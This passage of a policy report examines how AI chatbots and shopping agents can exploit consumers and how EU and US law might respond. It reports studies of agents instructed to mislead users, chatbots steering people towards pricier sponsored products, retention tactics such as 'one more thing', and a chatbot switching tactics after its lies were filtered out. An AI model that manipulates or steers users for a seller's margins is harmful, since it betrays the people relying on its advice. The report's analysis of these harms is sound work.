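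The chatbots in these experiments had nothing to gain from the errors. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) instructed some agents to work against users' goals. They were concerned with agents that try to take decisions away from people, but the study measured whether users accepted bad advice, not whether they handed over the decision. The users were also language models. They accepted the advice in 2% of cases when the agent made a single attempt without planning, 6% with a second attempt, 15% with planning, and 36% with both. People may respond differently, but the results suggest that a refusal protects a user less if the agent can plan and try again.

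### How much attention agents save

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) says that deferring to AI may still be rational when it is more accurate than people. On Shaw and Nave's figures, a chatbot that was right more than three times in eight would improve people's accuracy overall, because each right answer raises accuracy more than each wrong one lowers it. But higher overall accuracy may not leave people better off if the errors fall where they do the most damage. For example, a shop's AI assistant could answer every question about delivery correctly and mislead customers only about which laptop they need.

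Agents could also protect people from feeds. *Bonsai* describes feeds built from users' stated goals, and *Compass* (2026) reports a field study of software that removes videos matching a user's list of things to avoid. Such a tool has to learn from what people say they want. Kleinberg and colleagues note that even a browser plug-in meant to help users would promote whatever holds their attention if it learned only from their activity.

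There is less evidence about how much time agents save. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 40 people shopped with a conversational assistant and took about six minutes per session, but nobody shopped without it for comparison. In Yan's experiment, setting rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11. Total time, including setting the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving might grow over a longer period, since people would set the rules only once.

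Asking users fewer, more important questions may work better. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of requests to run a command, but 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Some of these rejections probably happen because users change their minds, but they show that people don't approve everything automatically. However, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent requests and an automatic reviewer they can barely control.

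### Whether conversation changes the mechanism

Companion apps use curiosity to hold attention, as feeds already did. A chatbot with "one more thing" to say and a feed that lines up another video can both work without giving people much enjoyment. But a chatbot can time its appeal better, because a goodbye shows that the user has decided to leave, whereas a feed has no such clear signal. Conversation also adds social pressure. In De Freitas and colleagues' sample of people who kept writing, 43% replied politely, even though borrowers had been quick to break promises to a machine.

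These additions could make a conversation harder to leave than a feed, but none of these studies compared the two. For agents that carry out tasks, the greater danger is that people pay too little attention. The best test of this is to plant unwanted actions and count how many of them people catch.

Time diaries or phone records would show whether AI companions or feeds take more of people's time, but not whether people wanted to spend it. In the table of videos, two users each watch 20, but only one benefits. Asking users whether they regret the time would help tell the two cases apart, but it could miss tactics like "one more thing" that people barely resent.

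The price at which people would quit can also be misleading. The user with *p* = 0.8 gains 6 from each visit, so she would refuse to give one up for less than 6. She would gain 10 if the videos were easy to stop watching, so the difficulty of stopping reduces her gain by 4. The most informative measure is therefore what people would pay in advance for a version without the features that make it hard to stop. A naive user would offer too little, so researchers should show her a record of her own use and then ask again. If people offered more per hour of use to remove these features from a companion app than from a feed, that would be good evidence that conversation had made the problem worse.

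## Whether existing law reaches exploitation by AI agents

Legislators wrote most of the law that applies to AI sellers with human sellers in mind. The American ban on deceptive trade practices dates from 1938, and the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices from 2005. How well these rules cover exploitation by AI agents is a rough test of whether the harm is new. The test is rough because a vaguely worded rule can cover almost anything, and because some gaps in the law predate AI. AI did not create a gap if the law would also fail to cover a human salesman who did the same thing.

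### What an enforcer must prove

The first two rules in the table come from the EU's AI Act and apply only to AI. The others apply to any seller, although the last covers only financial products.

| Rule | Conduct | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Makes a decision she would not otherwise have made, with actual or likely significant harm |
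| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Distorted behaviour, with actual or likely significant harm |
| EU unfair-practices directive | Misleading, aggressive or otherwise unprofessional selling | Likely to change the average consumer's decision |
| US deception rule | A claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Likely to affect her choice |
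| US unfairness rule | Any business practice | Substantial injury that she could not reasonably avoid and that no wider benefit outweighs |
| US ban on "abusive" financial practices | Taking unreasonable advantage of her lack of understanding, her inability to protect herself, or her reasonable reliance on the firm | No separate loss required |

None of these rules requires proof that the seller meant to harm anyone, so courts can mostly avoid the philosophers' dispute about intent. This is true even of the AI Act, despite its use of the word "purposefully". The Act covers techniques that have either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, and according to its preamble, nobody need have intended the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, extend the ban to software that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or from users'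 feedback. The guidelines are more lenient towards developers that took sensible precautions.

The rules differ much more on whether the person must suffer a loss. Under the EU directive, an enforcer only has to show that the practice was likely to change a decision, so the directive can cover steering that leaves the buyer no worse off. The AI Act also requires significant harm. The American ban on abusive practices comes closest to the definition of exploitation given earlier.

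### A lonely customer buys a laptop

Suppose a widow who lives alone talks to a shop's chatbot most evenings. She needs a laptop for email. The shop has told the chatbot to favour products with high margins, and a $900 laptop carries a "Sponsored" label because its maker pays for promotion. The chatbot tells her how much it enjoys their talks, says it thinks the $900 model is right for her, and barely mentions a $600 one. Everything it says about the two laptops is true. She buys the $900 model and loses $250 by the economists' measure, while the shop earns an extra $140.

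An enforcer using the AI Act's first ban could argue that the chatbot used her affection to make her less critical. Showing enough harm would be harder. The Act sets no minimum sum. Under the guidelines, enforcers consider factors such as how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they can undo it. A loss of $250 on a laptop she can return is unlikely to be enough, though a year of such purchases that used up her savings might be. The second ban mentions only harm to a person, but the first also mentions harm to a group, so an enforcer using the first could try adding up the losses of 10,000 similar customers, which would come to $2.5 million.

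The second ban probably does not cover her case. The guidelines say that loneliness does not normally count as a specific social situation, because anybody can be lonely, and they leave the exploitation of loneliness to the first ban. If she were 85 and the chatbot took advantage of her failing memory, the second ban would apply because of her age, but the enforcer would still have to prove significant harm.

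The EU's older directive is more promising. Its average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, and so would probably have compared the two laptops. But in a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can affect even such a person. The directive also protects groups who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could have foreseen the effect on them, but it doesn't list loneliness. A separate provision covers traders who exploit a misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgement, but only if they know about it. The widow told the chatbot that her husband had died, but nobody at the shop read the conversation, so a court would have to decide whether the shop knew.

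The simplest argument is that the chatbot misled her, which doesn't require any claim about her loneliness. It said the laptop was right for her, which implied that it had considered her needs, but it was following an instruction about margins. That could be misleading under both the EU directive and the American rule on deception, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The shop would point to the "Sponsored" label, but she could understand from it that somebody had paid to promote the laptop and still believe that the chatbot's advice was independent.

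The FTC could also call the practice unfair. It has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so it would not need to show that any one customer lost a large sum. The shop's best defence would be that customers could have avoided the loss by reading the description of the $600 model.

The ban on abusive practices covers consumer financial products and services, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that steered a shopper towards a laptop. It probably would apply if a lender's chatbot steered a borrower towards an expensive loan in the same way, particularly if the lender had presented the chatbot as her adviser. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the ban, explained that it did not have to prove substantial injury to show that a practice was abusive. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute did not change.

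A salesman who befriended the widow and gave the same advice would face nearly the same arguments under the directive and the American rules. This favours the view that AI makes an old harm cheaper to inflict. The case against the chatbot may be easier to prove, because the shop wrote down its instruction and the software saved the conversation. An enforcer could also run a test that isn't possible with a salesman, by deleting the instruction, repeating the same conversation many times and counting how often the chatbot still recommended the $900 laptop.

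### When the shopper is software

The older rules fit less well when a seller influences an AI agent that shops for someone. A human may never read a product description written to exploit an agent's preferences, so it is hard to apply the test of whether the description would mislead the average consumer. Courts could ask whether it would mislead an average shopping agent, but agents differ widely, and one line of instructions from the owner can change what sways them. A lie about the product would presumably still be unlawful, but truthful descriptions that win sales only because of a quirk in the agent are harder to judge.

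Human delegates offer some precedent, since a seller can also charm or bribe a personal shopper. But consumer rules assume that the buyer reads the offer. When software reads it instead, that mismatch is better evidence of a new legal problem than the widow's case, though it can arise even if software is no better than people at manipulation.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in all 27 member states. The explanatory memorandum to the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) falls between the first two views of AI. It concludes that the existing consumer directives are still necessary, but describes digital technology as letting "both old and new unfair commercial practices" reach consumers at scale.

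The proposal would help the widow in two ways. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new vulnerability test covers any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Recent bereavement could qualify, but feeling bored on an ordinary evening would not. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable, whatever their age or health (*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). The proposal would also ban all traders from running online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whereas the similar ban in the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms.

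Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal, so none of its rules bind the shop. The rules would apply a year after the final text enters into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of experts' reactions, gives 2030 as the latest date by which all of them would be binding.

Some lawyers doubted the need for another law. A&L Goodbody's *Digital Fairness Act*, an article the Irish law firm published before the proposal, describes the current consumer rules as "still bedding down" and notes that cross-border investigations were increasing every year. SVRV's *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a German policy brief, argues that enforcement can only be as good as the rules behind it. Both points have some force in the widow's case. The current directive probably covers the misleading advice, but the enforcer would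 spend much of the case arguing about what the shop knew and whether loneliness counts.

The DSA Observatory (2026) went further, proposing that exploiting "digital vulnerability" should in itself breach the professional standards that the directive sets for traders. That would suit writers who think personalised selling makes everyone vulnerable, but courts would have to distinguish exploiting a vulnerability from ordinary targeted selling.

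The AI Act is changing too, but the changes hardly affect this case. The Commission designed its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, to postpone the rules for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. A shopping assistant is not on the list of high-risk uses, and the bans on manipulation and exploitation already apply. During negotiations, Spain proposed adding another banned practice to Article 5. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Belgium supported the aim but did not want the addition to delay the package.

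### Disclosure and confirmation

Disclosure rules address secrecy, but they work only if people can use what they learn. Since November 2025, a New York law has required sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The FTC now also expects companies to disclose personalised prices, according to Consumer Reports' *Is That Price Personalized?*. But a customer getting a discount sees the same notice as one paying extra because of a mistake. Telling customers what other people paid would be more useful.

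The critics' best evidence on AI sellers is that labels did not significantly reduce steering in the e-book experiment. Another criticism, made by Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, is that the Digital Fairness Act leaves too much responsibility with users. She also reports the Commission's estimate that the whole proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year (about €30 per person in the EU), including lost time.

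Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* describes three settings in the proposal for agents that can complete purchases: the consumer can confirm every contract, confirm only some kinds, or let the agent act alone. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest, it would have to disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, whichever setting she chose. This rule would apply to the widow's chatbot if it could place the order itself, but not if it only gave advice.

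A confirmation screen might interrupt the sale, but people who supervise agents often approve actions they never asked for. The rule may do more good by changing how agents make money. Shoppers want agents that don't keep interrupting them, so providers would have a reason to charge a subscription instead of taking commissions. People who can't afford the subscription would then be left with an agent that has a conflict of interest.

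### Bans on particular techniques

Bans suit techniques that an inspector can recognise. According to Dolejš, the proposed regulation would forbid 62 practices in all circumstances, ten of them dark patterns. These include giving a false impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice.

Existing law can reach some dark patterns. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. But millions of customers had seen the screens in that case, whereas only the widow saw her conversation.

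The proposal addresses forgotten free trials. Consumers would get a reminder when the trial ended and would owe nothing afterwards unless they expressly agreed to continue. In a publication with colleagues, Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, warns that the rule covers only free trials, so a firm could avoid it by charging one euro.

That loophole illustrates the general objection to bans, that sellers switch to practices the list leaves out. Software may do the same without anyone planning it, as the booking chatbot did when researchers filtered out its lies. The Commission could add new dark patterns to the list without another law being passed. Sibony and colleagues support this power but want it to cover the whole list, including practices outside digital markets.

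### Duties of loyalty

A duty of loyalty addresses the conflict of interest itself. In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Owens and Law (2026), of the Groundwork Collaborative, argue that AI agents should owe their users what a lawyer or estate agent owes a client. An AI travel agent would have to book the cheapest flight that met the user's criteria, even if another airline paid the agent's developer more.

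In a study by researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton, most models, when given a commercial incentive, steered users towards more expensive sponsored products, sometimes at twice the price of identical ones. Walmart's chief executive has said that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. This is weak evidence that the assistant is disloyal to shoppers, since people with more to buy may be more likely to use one.

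The best objection to a duty of loyalty is that nobody can fully specify what it requires. Owens and Law reply that a company unable to ensure its agent's good faith has a reason not to release it. That reply is hasty, because human agents make mistakes too, and the law usually requires them to be honest and reasonably careful, a standard a developer could also meet. The harder problem is that most purchases are more complicated than the flight in Owens and Law's example. When price is not the only criterion, a court has to decide whether recommending a faster laptop was disloyal or a reasonable guess about what the user wanted.

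Legal 500 describes the European confirmation rule as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. The rule is much weaker than the duty Owens and Law want, because a provider could recommend the worse product as long as it disclosed the payment and the user clicked "confirm".

A loyal agent also needs access to the platforms where its user shops. In August 2026 an American appeals court lifted a preliminary order that Amazon had obtained against Comet, a shopping agent made by Perplexity. The court held that, on the evidence so far, the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems for the purposes of the federal computer-misuse law. The ruling makes it harder for a platform to use that law to keep out independent agents, but it does not require those agents to be loyal to their users.

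### Audits

Audits can help regulators see what software tells each customer. For example, a regulator could open 2,000 chats with the shop as invented customers who need a laptop for email, and have half of them mention that they live alone. If the chatbot recommended the $900 model to 50% of the customers who mentioned living alone and 40% of the others, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The regulator could then order the shop to remove the instruction about margins and repeat the test.

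Audits also make fines more effective by making detection more likely. Suppose the shop earns an extra $140 on each of 10,000 such sales, or $1.4 million. If it has a 5% chance of being caught, only a fine above $28 million would make the practice unprofitable on average. If audits raised that chance to 50%, a fine above $2.8 million would be enough. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission fine firms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in certain cross-border cases. That maximum reaches $28 million only for firms with a turnover of about $470 million or more.

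Auditors who test a chatbot with invented customers may miss the people it misleads, since a chatbot can learn to mislead only its most susceptible users. The auditors have to know which weaknesses to imitate, and the chatbot may exploit one they haven't thought of. They could also examine records of real conversations, though this would intrude on customers' privacy.

### Limits on personal data and personal prices

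Limits on the use of personal data address a seller's ability to find individual weaknesses. American states and cities have concentrated on prices. New Jersey's governor signed a ban on surveillance pricing for groceries in July 2026, along with a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) reports that the ban covers data from cameras and sensors in shops as well as data collected online. New York City's council has approved a wider ban on using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods and services, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

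The proposed European rule is much narrower. It would ban personalised prices only where they are likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out, which avoids forcing them to build files on their customers' weaknesses but also protects those who choose not to find out. The Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising omits it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

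Bans on personalized prices also take away discounts, and most customers in the ZipRecruiter trial did better with personalized prices. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* recommends going beyond disclosure by limiting harmful uses of data and giving consumers more control over how firms use it to set prices. That could preserve harmless discounts, if regulators can tell which uses are harmful.

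A rule about prices would not have helped the widow, because she paid the same $900 as everybody else. To protect her, a rule would have to stop the shop from using what she said about her life to decide what to recommend and how. A complete ban would also stop the chatbot from using the fact that she has poor eyesight and needs a large screen. A narrower ban could let it use what she said about the laptop she needs but not what she said about her husband, although customers often mention both in the same sentence.
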